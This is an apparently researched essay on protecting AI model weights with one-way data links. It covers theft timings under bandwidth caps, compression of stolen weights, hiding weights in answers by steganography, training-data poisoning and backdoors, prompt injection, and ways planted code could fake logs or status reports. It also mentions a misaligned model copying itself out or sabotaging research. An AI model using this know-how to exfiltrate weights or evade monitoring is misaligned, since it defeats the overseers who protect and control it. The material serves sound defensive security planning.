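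An agency must use a diode of at least EAL4 between a network marked for New Zealand eyes only and a foreign network, on top of the requirements in the table. GCSB also advises agencies to monitor the volume of data crossing the link, since a sudden change may be a sign of an attack. This monitoring could catch a thief sending large files over an outward link, but it would miss a program that leaks a key by blinking a light.

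The table ranks networks only by secrecy. A city's water controls might hold nothing classified and so have no row in the table, even though a saboteur might rather attack them than any SECRET network. A plant has to rank its systems by the damage that tampering could do, as the NRC does with its concentric levels for nuclear power stations.

### Assurance for a link that answers back

The Pump needs a different kind of proof because its designers deliberately let acknowledgements through from high to low. They have to show that this return path carries almost no information. In *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997) planned how to show this while they were still designing the device.

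The assurance argument for the Pump has to explain to an independent team of certifiers why the design confines the security-critical work to a few simple parts, and why they should trust those parts. It also has to show that the Pump does what it is supposed to do and nothing else.

Kang and his co-authors describe the Pump at six levels of detail, from requirements in plain English down to the finished C++ code, and check each step:

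1. Human reviewers compare the requirements for the Pump's behaviour with the needs of the networks that it joins.
2. Covert-channel analysis, simulation and automatic consistency checks test the logical design against those requirements.
3. Traceability checks show which physical module performs each part of the logical design.
4. Reviewers check that the specification of each module matches the physical design.
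5. Formal proof tests whether each module's internal design meets its specification.
6. Tests on the finished code, with a tool that measures how much of the code they have exercised, check the implementation.

They don't require formal proof everywhere. Proof may suit a simple security rule, while thorough testing may suit complicated code or a speed requirement. They also warn that a more formal argument isn't necessarily more convincing, because a certifier who can't read the notation has to take it on trust.

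The design shortens the argument. One piece of software talks only to the high side and another only to the low side, and they never communicate directly. In normal operation they share three things in memory: the buffer of messages, a count of how full it is, and the moving average of the high side's speed. The buffer carries information only upwards, so reviewers can concentrate on the count and the average, the only ways for the high side to influence the low side while messages are flowing.

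The argument doesn't cover wrappers, the small programs that adapt each application to the Pump. They run on ordinary computers in the low or high network, and the Pump's secrecy doesn't depend on them, so the owner can replace one without repeating the evaluation. The Pump's own acknowledgement is a seven-byte header with no data.

Connection failures were harder to contain. The designers kept error recovery to a minimum because each recovery feature adds code to verify, but the Pump still has to tell the low side when a connection to the high side breaks. A hostile high program can therefore break connections on purpose to leak information. To limit this, the designers impose a minimum time τ before a connection can restart, and they log the connections that break often. They estimate that the remaining leak is at worst about one bit per connection in each period τ.

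With ten connections and τ set to one minute, the leak would run at ten bits a minute, and a 256-bit key would get out in about 26 minutes. Kang and colleagues expect the logs to expose any leak of a meaningful size, but someone would have to read them within that half hour to stop it. Logs read the next morning would only show how the key got out. With τ set to one day, the same leak would take almost four weeks and leave a record of broken connections each day, but an honest connection that failed would also have to wait a day to restart.

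The 1997 report is a plan, written when testing of the design against its requirements had only just begun. It still shows how much work a single returning acknowledgement creates. The security argument for a bare diode consists of a few lines of formal policy, an inspection of the optical parts, and a measurement of the power supply.

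## Which direction a model-weight enclave needs

An AI company needs its weights to stay both secret and unaltered, and a single one-way link can guarantee only one of these. The inward link is the better starting point for a weight enclave because a company that notices tampering can restore a clean copy, but it can't recall stolen weights. However, a model behind an inward link can't send out answers, so the designer has to decide how much, if anything, to let back out.

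### The argument for an inward link

The argument has four premises:

1. The weights are inside the enclave.
2. To steal them over a network, a thief needs information about them to leave the enclave.
3. A person, a program or an AI model inside may be trying to get them out.
4. A link that carries nothing outwards stops the theft even then.

The link protects only the copies of the weights behind it, and a developer usually has several, including versions saved during training, backups, and the copies that serve customers. If one of them sits on an ordinary server, a thief can take that one instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights in a small number of buildings from training through deployment so that another country can monitor every use of the model. A company that only fears theft also needs to confine its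 weights this way.

Attackers need information to leave the enclave even if they don't copy the weight file. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an attacker who only sends questions to a model and reads its answers can, over time, recover approximate weights or details of the architecture. The attacker can also train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Both methods use answers that the company meant to send, so they work over any link that lets answers out. A link that only carries data inward stops them because no answers leave the enclave.

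The choice between the two directions depends on whether the enclave could contain a hostile insider. If the company could trust everything in the enclave, an outward link would be enough, because nobody outside could send in a command and nothing inside would leak the weights. Tinfoil Chat's source computer relies on this kind of trust, but it is one small machine that its owner sets up once. An enclave contains a very large number of chips, takes in training data from many sources, and runs software that changes often. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism.

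They also count the model itself as a possible insider, since a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Their draft has no measures specific to this case, though they expect the defences against foreign states to cover much of it. A capable model would be hard to contain with an outward link, because it could plan a theft without instructions from outside.

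Any inward link guarantees the last premise for its receiving side, even if attackers control every computer in the enclave. The owner still has to rule out other ways for data to leave, such as a power supply that a hostile program can switch on and off or a screen that faces a window.

### The need to answer

The main objection is that an enclave that returns nothing can't serve users. RAND noted in 2024 that most uses of a leading model require it to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate it. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), companies running models for customers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day through their data centres.

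One option is to bring the user to the model. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes a terminal for hospitals, banks and defence agencies that runs a model on its own processor. The terminal receives data through a receive-only broadcast signal or a data diode, and has no network connection for sending anything back. Its output leaves only as light, so someone has to be in view of it to read an answer. Srinivasan's company has filed a provisional patent application on parts of the design. Srinivasan and Vasu were mainly concerned with keeping remote attackers away from the terminal, not with theft of the weights.

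Data can still leave through a screen, though slowly. Suppose a hostile program displays a new QR code every second, each of the largest standard size, which holds 2,953 bytes, while an employee films the screen on a phone. Copying a one-terabyte file this way would take almost 11 years. If the program first shrank the file a hundredfold, it would take 39 days.

The other option is to add a slow outward link. The enclave then loses the inward link's guarantee of confidentiality, and its protection depends on how long it would take to send the weights out.

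### How long the weights take to leave

A one-terabyte weight file (8 trillion bits) would take about 2.2 hours to leave the enclave at 1 gigabit a second. At 1 megabit a second it would take 93 days, which seems long enough for someone to notice.

A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately and at full speed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of computation to repair after it arrives.

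Their method splits each layer's weights into small groups and uses clustering to build a codebook, a short list of typical groups. It then stores each group as the number of its nearest match in the list, and repeats the process up to four times on the remaining error. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook and trains the model briefly to repair the damage.

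Brown and colleagues claim compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss. For a weight file of one terabyte, that gives:

| Outward speed | Uncompressed | 16 times smaller | 32 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6 days | 3 days | 22 hours |
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 19 months | 290 days | 93 days |

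The evidence is better for the low end of the range than for the high end. The tests used small models whose weights normally take 16 bits each. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight, making it about 14 times smaller. After the repair training, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, compared with 56.5% for the original. At 0.58 bits per weight, about 28 times smaller, the score fell to 48.4%.

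A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. Its score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed about 11 times, although Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. Their case for compression of 100 times or more rests largely on Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights. They measured how far that model's rebuilt weights were from the originals but did not test how well the rebuilt model worked.

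These factors also assume that the stolen file stores each weight in 16 bits. If the company already stores its weights in 4 bits, a thief who could compress the 16-bit version 16-fold can compress the 4-bit version only 4-fold.

Still, someone building a facility to last several years should plan for the 100-fold column. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress, and a thief with a state's resources could do far more repair training than they did. With 100-fold compression, a thief could send out a one-terabyte file in less than a day at one megabit a second.

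### How many answers fit under a cap

The designer can work backwards from the shortest theft that the company can tolerate. If the weights take up M bits, the thief can shrink them k times, and the theft must last at least t seconds, the outward speed R can be at most

R = M / (k t).

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues observe that a leak lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. If the company wants a leak to take at least one year, with M at 8 trillion bits and k at 100, the cap is about 2,500 bits a second, slower than a 1990s dial-up modem.

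A cap of 2,500 bits a second still allows a useful amount of text. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages a day, which they put at 240,000 bits. The cap allows 216 million bits a day, enough for 900 such users, which would serve a research team but not the public. At ten pages each, 100 million users would receive 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the weight file. A cap high enough for them would let the whole file out in eight hours, even if the weights were not compressed.

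Compressing the answers lets the company serve more people under the same cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rewrite its answers concisely and then encoded the result with a language model's predictions of the next word. This cut the text to about 3% of its original size, which would raise the number of users under the 2,500-bit cap to about 30,000.

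They also tried a far more extreme method, modelled on twenty questions. A small model, which could run outside the enclave, tries a problem and writes yes-or-no questions about its solution. A large model answers them, and the small model revises its work. Only the answers have to cross the outward link, one bit each. On problems that the small model had failed and a larger one had solved, ten answers let the small model solve between 23% and 72% on easier tests and between 7% and 38% on harder ones.

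Much of that gain didn't come from the large model. As a control, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues had the small model answer its own questions. On a set of school maths problems, the control rescued 19% and the full method 23%. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, the control rescued 11% and the full method 7%. The ten bits help on some tasks, but a company could not yet use them in place of its model's full answers.

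The cap limits only speed, so it does little to protect small secrets. At 10 kilobits a second, a ten-page description of a new training method takes 24 seconds to send. Training methods are also valuable, and RAND covers them in a separate report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues.

#### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A company with many millions of users can't set a cap this low, so it has to check the model's answers for weights. A thief who controls the computer running the model can use steganography to hide weights in ordinary-looking answers, for example by making the model choose between two equally natural words according to the next bit of the weight file.

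Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take. They imagine a service with 100 million daily users and a 3.6-terabyte model. The attacker runs up to 200,000 fake accounts and hides one bit in every ten of the text they receive. With no compression, their formula gives

2.88 × 10¹³ / (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days.

If the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief has about a 0.25% chance of finishing. Compressing the weights by a factor of 32 cuts the theft to 188 days and raises the thief's chance to 83%. If every user also receives one image a day, the theft takes less than four days. Brown and colleagues assume the daily chance of detection is fixed, but acknowledge that a busier thief would probably be easier to notice.

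Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose checking the answers by repeating the computation. A language model picks each word partly at random, using a number called a seed, so anyone with the weights and the seed can run the model again and see which word it should have picked. Small differences between computers make the match imperfect, so the thief can still hide a little information in the answers. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the information he could hide to under 0.5% of the traffic. Stealing one terabyte through a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take over 200 days instead of one.

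Compression reduces this gain too. If the thief can shrink the file to a sixteenth of its size, the 200 days become 12 or 13. The checking computer needs its own copy of the weights, so it belongs inside an enclave, and it must be separate from the machines it checks. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues add that their check can't catch a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the rerun would produce the same answer.

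### Four designs and three attackers

The company has four basic ways to connect the enclave. Suppose each link runs at 1 gigabit a second, except the slow outward one, which runs at 10 kilobits. The remote intruder controls the network outside the enclave and starts with no help inside. The planted code is already in the enclave, perhaps in a chip, a software library or the model. The insider is an employee with an account on the enclave's computers. The table gives the outcome if each tries to steal a one-terabyte weight file over the link:

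| Design | Remote intruder | Planted code | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward link only | Can't get in over the link | Sends the file in 2.2 hours | Sends the file in 2.2 hours |
| Inward link only | May get in, but can't get the file out | Can't send the file | Can't send the file, but may carry it out |
| Opposed pair, equal speeds | May get in and take the file in 2.2 hours | Sends the file in 2.2 hours | Sends the file in 2.2 hours |
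| Opposed pair, slow outward link | May get in, then needs 25 years, or 93 days with 100-fold compression | The same times | The same times, but may carry the file out |

The outward link protects best against a remote intruder, who can't even damage the weights. It offers no protection against anyone already inside. Without an inward link, the model can't receive questions, and each update has to arrive on a disk that could carry planted code.

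If the enclave has only the inward link, no attacker can get the weights out over the network. The remote intruder may still hide a malicious program in the data the enclave imports, and that program could corrupt the model.

The equal pair of one-way links, one inward and one outward, is as weak as an ordinary cable because data can travel in a loop. It is worse for the company than an outward link alone because the intruder can also send instructions and new tools to the planted code.

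The slow outward link protects the weights less than the inward link alone, but more than the equal pair. The intruder can direct his program inside at nearly full speed, because commands are small and travel on the fast link. Reports come back at 10 kilobits a second, which is plenty for a list of files, but he can't take the weights quickly. The company therefore gains time, which helps only if someone is watching the traffic and can shut the link down.

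None of the designs stops an insider from carrying out a disk, but they differ in how much risk he must take. If the outward link is fast, he can steal the weights from his desk. If it is slow or missing, he has to get a disk past the guards. Thiergart and colleagues make this harder by requiring two people to be present in the protected rooms and two approvals for critical operations on the weights. An insider could also tamper with the speed limiter, so it needs the same two-person rule.

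### Storage, training and inference

An enclave that only stores weights, such as one for backups, is the easiest case because it has no users to answer and can have just an inward link. If the company needs the backup, two people can fetch it on an encrypted disk. The link does little to protect the backup from an insider, but a secure device could. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends research on hardware that keeps custody of the weights, and cautions that it would not be a complete solution on its own.

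Training needs a great deal of data to go in and very little to come out, though researchers do need measurements that show whether the run is going well. If the enclave reports 100 measurements a second at 32 bits each, it sends out 3,200 bits a second. At that rate, a thief who took over the whole stream would need 79 years to extract a one-terabyte file, or 290 days with 100-fold compression. The slow opposed pair suits this work, but a company willing to send people into the building to read the measurements could use an inward link alone.

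Training one model at several sites is much harder. The sites have to keep combining what they have learned, usually by exchanging a number for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model. A link fast enough for these exchanges is also fast enough for an attacker to steal the model. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their ban on network connections between enclaves may rule out training across several sites. They speculate about a form of training in which couriers carry the combined updates between sites once a day.

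When training ends, the weights move from the training enclave to the inference enclave, where the model will run. A designer might connect the two with a one-way link that is outward for the training enclave, inward for the inference enclave, and able to carry the whole model. This link does not protect the training enclave's secrets, so the training enclave depends on the inference enclave to keep whatever it receives secret.

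One-way links may also form a loop. If the training enclave sends weights to the inference enclave, the inference enclave sends answers to the researchers' network, and that network sends code to the training enclave, an attacker can get in through the code and take data out through the answers. A secret in the training enclave is then only as safe as the inference enclave's outgoing link.

Thiergart and colleagues require couriers for this transfer as well, since they use encrypted physical media for anything too large for the outward cap. This is practical because the copies that serve users stay unchanged through millions of requests, as *CloakLM* (2026) notes, so a company might need only a few trips for each model. The disk should be useless to anyone who steals it on the way. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that receive encrypted weights and decrypt them only inside the chip,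 so the key never has to travel with the disk.

Inference is the hardest of the three because its purpose is to send out answers. CloakLM adds that inference often runs on rented chips in shared data centres in many locations. Each location holds a copy of the weights and needs its own enclave.

Running more enclaves also weakens the cap. If 100 enclaves run the same model, each with an outward link of 10 kilobits a second, planted code could send a different hundredth of the file from each. At their combined rate of 1 megabit a second, a one-terabyte file would leak in 93 days, or in 22 hours after 100-fold compression. The company should therefore divide a single limit among all the enclaves.

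This suggests keeping the most capable model for a small number of uses. A few enclaves can serve the company's own researchers through slow outward links, while the public uses a less valuable model that the company can protect less strictly.

### What the published proposals ask for

RAND's 2024 study based its recommendations on the size of the weights. A file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed, and most work with a model doesn't need free access to the whole file, so a company can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying.

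Thiergart and colleagues also rely on the weights being large. Their hardware cap on the traffic leaving each weight enclave holds even if nobody detects a theft. They say a company needs other controls if its weights are not substantially larger than its outputs. The draft gives no figure for the cap. Each company has to set its own, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and the drafters list the right threshold among their open questions.

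They also suggest ways to stay within the cap. Systems that need a lot of the model's output can run inside the enclave. Software can remove the model's working from an answer and send out only the conclusion. A model in the enclave can also send out only the plan for an experiment and leave less capable models outside to carry it out.

Traffic leaving an enclave reaches only the company's SL5 Network, so a thief also needs a way out of that network, unless an accomplice already works there. But the SL5 Network may connect several sites over encrypted lines, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance lines against the most capable states.

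RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) covers a narrower problem. It describes purpose-built facilities that run finished models and are meant to reach Security Level 5. The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts joined by data diodes, and data cross between them using mathematically verified protocols. The software is fixed, connections are limited and few people can enter.

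*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a related set of slides by Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026), shows how a designer might arrive at such restrictions. They started from the losses an AI data centre must avoid and removed every step and feature it didn't need. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, minimal staff on site, and a service whose users can tolerate delays. They also concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

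The SL5 draft and RAND's inference design differ mainly in what they expect the enclave to do:

| | SL5 draft standard | RAND's inference data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training, running and studying models | Running finished models |
| Main network control | Hardware cap on outgoing traffic | Data diodes between separated parts |
| Software | Changes, after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Intended users | AI companies' own researchers | National security, emergency response and pilot projects |
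| Readiness | Aims at 2028 or 2029; some of the chip features don't exist yet | Possible today with proven technology, according to RAND |

RAND can more easily claim readiness because the task is smaller. A facility with fixed software doesn't need a way to accept new code every day, and an emergency service has far fewer users than a public chatbot. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its claim covers the parts and not a working facility.

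RAND wants its facilities to protect both the confidentiality and the integrity of the weights. Diodes can't guarantee both for the computer that runs the model, because it has to take in questions from outside and send out answers that depend on the weights. A designer can put questions and answers on separate links and separate machines, as Tinfoil Chat does, but both paths still connect to the computer that holds the weights. Diodes can make sure that every answer leaves through a single exit, where the company can limit the data rate and inspect what leaves.

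## What an inward link leaves exposed: sabotage, updates and monitoring

An inward link stops a thief from copying the weights over the network, but it delivers anything the sender puts into it. A saboteur can send in poisoned training data or a tampered program, and either can do damage without any return traffic. The link also keeps the enclave's alarms and logs from reaching security staff outside.

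### How little a saboteur has to send

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish attacks that only make a model worse from attacks that make it work for the attacker, which they call subversion. A developer can usually detect a worse model by tracking its scores on standard tests. The crudest subversion gives the model a general political slant, which ordinary testing should reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees a normal model. The most ambitious subversion is a secret loyalty, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests in any situation, without a trigger.

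Banerjee and Aarne expect most attackers to use poisoned data. Attackers might poison the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, or for post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to implant a backdoor during pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, each containing a snippet of ordinary writing, a trigger, and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model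 write nonsense after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

They scored the attack by giving each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

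No practical speed limit would keep out 250 poisoned documents. At four bytes a token, they total 1.7 megabytes, which would cross a 1-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 milliseconds and a 10-kilobit-per-second link in 22 minutes. A one-terabyte weight file takes 2.2 hours on the faster link.

The backdoor made the model produce nonsense, which is easy to measure and mostly a nuisance to users, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives post-training. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They also don't know whether a subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code on cue, would need more poison. But when they poisoned fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) to make a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered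 much more than their share of the data, even as the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Someone may already have done this outside a laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne cite an account, co-written by a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, of how he placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was later trained on that text, and users could then bypass its safety restrictions.

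A company can't rely on finding such documents by reading samples. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model in the experiment was trained on about 260 million of them, and about one in a million was poisoned. A team that read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one.

The second way for attackers to get in is through software. Guo and Tomlinson recount that in December 2022 attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, through torchtriton, a malicious package on which it depended. They also cite research on tampering with the weights themselves through Rowhammer attacks, which read the same parts of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring parts. Researchers have shown that these attacks work on AI chips and can badly reduce a model's accuracy. A planted program with access to the stored weight file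 could edit it directly.

Faulty hardware makes this kind of sabotage somewhat harder to identify. Many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests and then occasionally return a wrong result without an error message, so a company whose model suddenly gets worse has to consider a bad chip as well as an attack.

### Staging, screening and their limits

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires all external data to arrive first in a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automatic detectors screen it there for poisoned training data, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other hostile content. The screening covers text, images, audio, video and code, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data. The company keeps samples of what it catches and records which version of the detector screened each item, so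 it can rescan old data when the detectors improve.

Under the detailed rules, human reviewers decide what happens to an item only when a detector has flagged it, found it ambiguous or failed to process it. A poisoned document that fools the detector could therefore enter without anybody reading it.

Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of adversarial content an open research problem, and they consider the best available measures insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They ask companies to invest in research, but list among their open questions whether the research will ever succeed.

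Recent results support their caution. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences that filter or rewrite fine-tuning data, and none reliably removed the poison, even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked. Unlike the attack in the pretraining experiment, this one depended on the poisoned share of the data, so an attacker would need to control much of a fine-tuning set. Auditing the finished model sometimes revealed the tampering, but less often when a trigger hid it.

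Companies therefore can't rely on data screening alone. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends securing the process that builds the model, testing the model and monitoring it in use. According to Microsoft, testing for known bad behaviour is fairly simple, but it is much harder to be confident that nobody has planted unknown bad behaviour, and no complex system can guarantee that every risk has been removed.

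The SL5 draft's rule for code is much stricter. The company has to test and sign everything that runs in a weight enclave, keep a list of approved programs, and ban interactive coding there. The AI chips must also reject unsigned code, including the small programs that carry out individual operations. Experiments that an AI model writes for itself run outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges, so most new and unreviewed code never needs to cross the inward link. Training data can't be kept out in a similar way, because the model has to learn from it inside the enclave.

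### Updates and what a signature shows

A power station's controllers may run the same firmware for years, and when a new version arrives, the staff can spend a week checking one disk. A weight enclave, by contrast, may take in new code, training data and researchers' questions every working day. RAND's inference design avoids much of this by keeping the software unchanged, but a company still developing its models can't do that.

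Frequent updates give an attacker more chances. If reviewers catch 99% of tampered updates, an attacker who tries once a year has a 1% chance of success. One who tries every week has a chance of

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

of getting at least one through in a year. The company would notice some of his failures, so a careful attacker would try less often, but the steady flow also gives him more to hide among.

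Signatures prevent a large group of attacks. To sign an update, the company calculates a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters even one character, and combines it with a private key. The enclave holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. This suits an inward link because checking a signature needs no reply. If an intruder takes over the sending computer, he can still interrupt deliveries, but the enclave will reject an approved program he has altered or a program of his own.

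Because the link has no return path, the enclave can't check with a server whether the company has withdrawn a signing key, perhaps because somebody stole it, as a computer on an ordinary network can. The company has to send in the list of withdrawn keys regularly, and an intruder on the sending side can hold the list back. The intruder can also resend an old update that has a valid signature and a known flaw. The enclave can block this by rejecting any version older than the one it runs. The company can also send a signed, numbered and dated message every day, even when there is nothing to update, so that staff inside notice if deliveries stop.

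A signature proves only that somebody with the key signed that exact file. If a company had built its software with the malicious PyTorch package and signed the result, every chip in the enclave would have accepted it. The company has to find malicious code before signing, and its tests may miss code that stays inactive until a certain date.

Signed programs that are each harmless can be dangerous in combination. Thiergart and colleagues describe an attack in which a compromised host computer, the ordinary machine that gives the AI chip its work, runs approved operations in an order that nobody approved to extract confidential data. They suggest that the chip could check the whole sequence, or that the company could combine operations into larger units and verify each unit. They don't yet know whether either approach is practical for training and research.

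A signature on training data shows who collected the data and that nobody has changed them since. If the collector downloaded 250 poisoned pages, all 250 will pass the signature check. Signed questions have the same weakness. The enclave can confirm which researcher sent a question, but the researcher may be asking the model to summarize a document in which an outsider has hidden instructions for the model. Guo and Tomlinson call this prompt injection, and they consider language models particularly vulnerable to it because the models usually have to handle untrusted input.

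The signing key also becomes a target. Like any key, it's small, and whoever steals it can send the enclave programs that pass every check. The machine that holds it needs the same protection from tampering as the enclave, and the company could extend the SL5 draft's two-person approval to every signature.

### Watching an enclave that can't report

An intruder who gets past these checks may set off alarms inside the enclave, but an inward link can't transmit those alarms outside it. If a planted program starts deleting saved copies of the model at two in the morning, security staff elsewhere receive nothing. They also can't treat a sudden silence as a warning, as they could on an ordinary network, because an enclave with only an inward link never sends anything out.

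Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, published in July 2026, divides an AI data centre into four zones and assigns monitoring, logging and the detection of unusual activity to the Management Zone. This work is typically done through a security operations centre, where a team watches for attacks. The draft calls for automatic, real-time logging wherever data are handled, and suggests recording users' questions and the model's answers to help catch anyone trying to copy the model by distillation.

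The draft allows high-security sites to limit the speed of traffic in and out, but it doesn't mention one-way links, so it doesn't cover how a team outside the boundary would get the logs if nothing could leave. NIST took public comments until 25 September 2026 and could address this in the final version.

#### Staff inside

The simplest remedy is to put the security team inside the enclave's building. Nothing then has to leave over the network, so the inward link keeps its full guarantee of confidentiality.

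Monitoring inside the enclave requires many trusted people. Under the SL5 draft's two-person rule, two people must be on duty around the clock. That is 336 hours of work a week, which takes nine people on 40-hour weeks, and more with holidays and illness. Each needs the highest clearance in the draft, and each is another insider whom a foreign state could bribe or threaten. If they find malicious code they don't understand, they can't send it to a specialist without carrying out a disk, which could also hold the weights.

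The company can protect the logs with a second one-way link, entirely inside the building. The enclave's machines send their logs over it to a separate server, where the staff read them. An intruder who controls the machines can add false entries, but he can erase earlier ones only by sending data that takes over the log server. That server should therefore run as little software as possible.

#### A narrow outward link for logs

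The company could instead add a slow link that carries logs to a team outside, which turns the enclave's connection into an opposed pair. Stolen weights could then leave through the log link, but its speed would limit how fast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that moving a model of 70 billion weights at 5 kilobits a second, with one byte per weight, takes over three years, or 13 days with 100-fold compression. A one-terabyte file would take 51 years, or six months with the same compression.

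At 5 kilobits a second the link carries 54 megabytes a day. If a log entry takes 200 bytes, that is about three entries a second for a building that may contain thousands of servers. Software inside has to choose which entries to send, and an intruder who controls that software can leave out the ones that record his activity.

Even untampered logs may also reveal researchers' questions, experiment names and training-run settings, all of which would interest a competitor. A planted program could hide a 256-bit key in the log traffic and send it out in a twentieth of a second. If the enclave already has a slow outward link for answers, the logs have to count toward that link's limit, since a separate allowance would give a thief more capacity.

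#### Summaries

The enclave could send much less, such as one of 16 status codes every hour, with meanings like "normal", "storage fault" and "send a team". Each code is 4 bits, so the link would carry 96 bits a day. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take over 200 million years to send, or more than two million if compressed a hundredfold, but a 256-bit key would take 64 hours.

The outside team learns little from a code beyond when to go in. A planted program that controls the reporting machine could also keep sending "normal". The company can make both false reports and leaks harder by having two people inside read the logs and enter the code by hand, so that the program would have to mislead them first.

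The enclave might also send out a hash of its log once a day. The outside team could later compare the hashes with the log to see whether anybody had rewritten it. Each hash uses 256 bits of outward traffic, and a hostile program could send a key in its place. The team would discover this only when it next compared the hashes with the log.

| Remedy | What the outside team learns | What planted code can send out | Main cost |
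|---|---|---|---|
| Staff inside | What the staff report in person | Nothing over the network | At least nine more trusted insiders |
| Log link at 5 kilobits a second | About three log entries a second | One terabyte in 51 years, or six months with 100-fold compression; a key in 0.05 seconds | Logs reveal research |
| Hourly status code | One of 16 conditions | A key in 64 hours | No detail, and possibly a false "normal" |

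An enclave that only stores weights has little activity to watch, so staff inside are enough to monitor it. A training enclave changes daily, and adding the hourly code would let the outside team know when to intervene, with very little loss of secrecy. Fuller logs make more sense for an enclave that already sends out answers, because it has given up the inward link's guarantee.

The company can do some monitoring on the sending side without weakening the secrecy of the weights. It can keep a copy of everything it sends in and search it later for the source of an attack. It can also install each update first on an outside test system that holds a less valuable model, where the security team can watch everything. This would catch a program that misbehaves wherever it runs, but not one that misbehaves only when it detects the real weights.

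### Theft compared with tampering

The case for an inward link is that a company can restore altered weights but can't recall stolen ones, though restoring weights may be difficult. The company can detect any later change to a weight file if it records the file's hash when it makes the file and checks the file against that hash before every use. But if a backdoor came from the training data, it was already in the file when the company calculated the hash, so the check passes. The company then has to go back to a checkpoint, a version it saved during training, from before the model read the poisoned data. If that data is scattered throughout pretraining, as in the 72-model experiment, there may be no useful checkpoint that early, and the company would have to clean the data and retrain the model.

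If the company keeps checkpoints for 30 days and somebody altered the model 60 days ago, every remaining copy is bad. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) advises operators to plan for slow recoveries and for intruders who stay undetected for a long time. It also notes that the cost of idle computers complicates any decision to stop and investigate. A manager who suspects sabotage may hesitate to halt a training run that costs millions of dollars.

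Keeping more checkpoints for longer would help protect against tampering, but each one is a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, and so another target for a thief. Storing the checkpoints in a separate enclave limits the risk of theft, and write-once media would stop an intruder from overwriting them.

The machines must also be clean when the weights are restored. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk, because it sits in the chips that start the computer. If it altered the weights once, it can alter the restored copy too.

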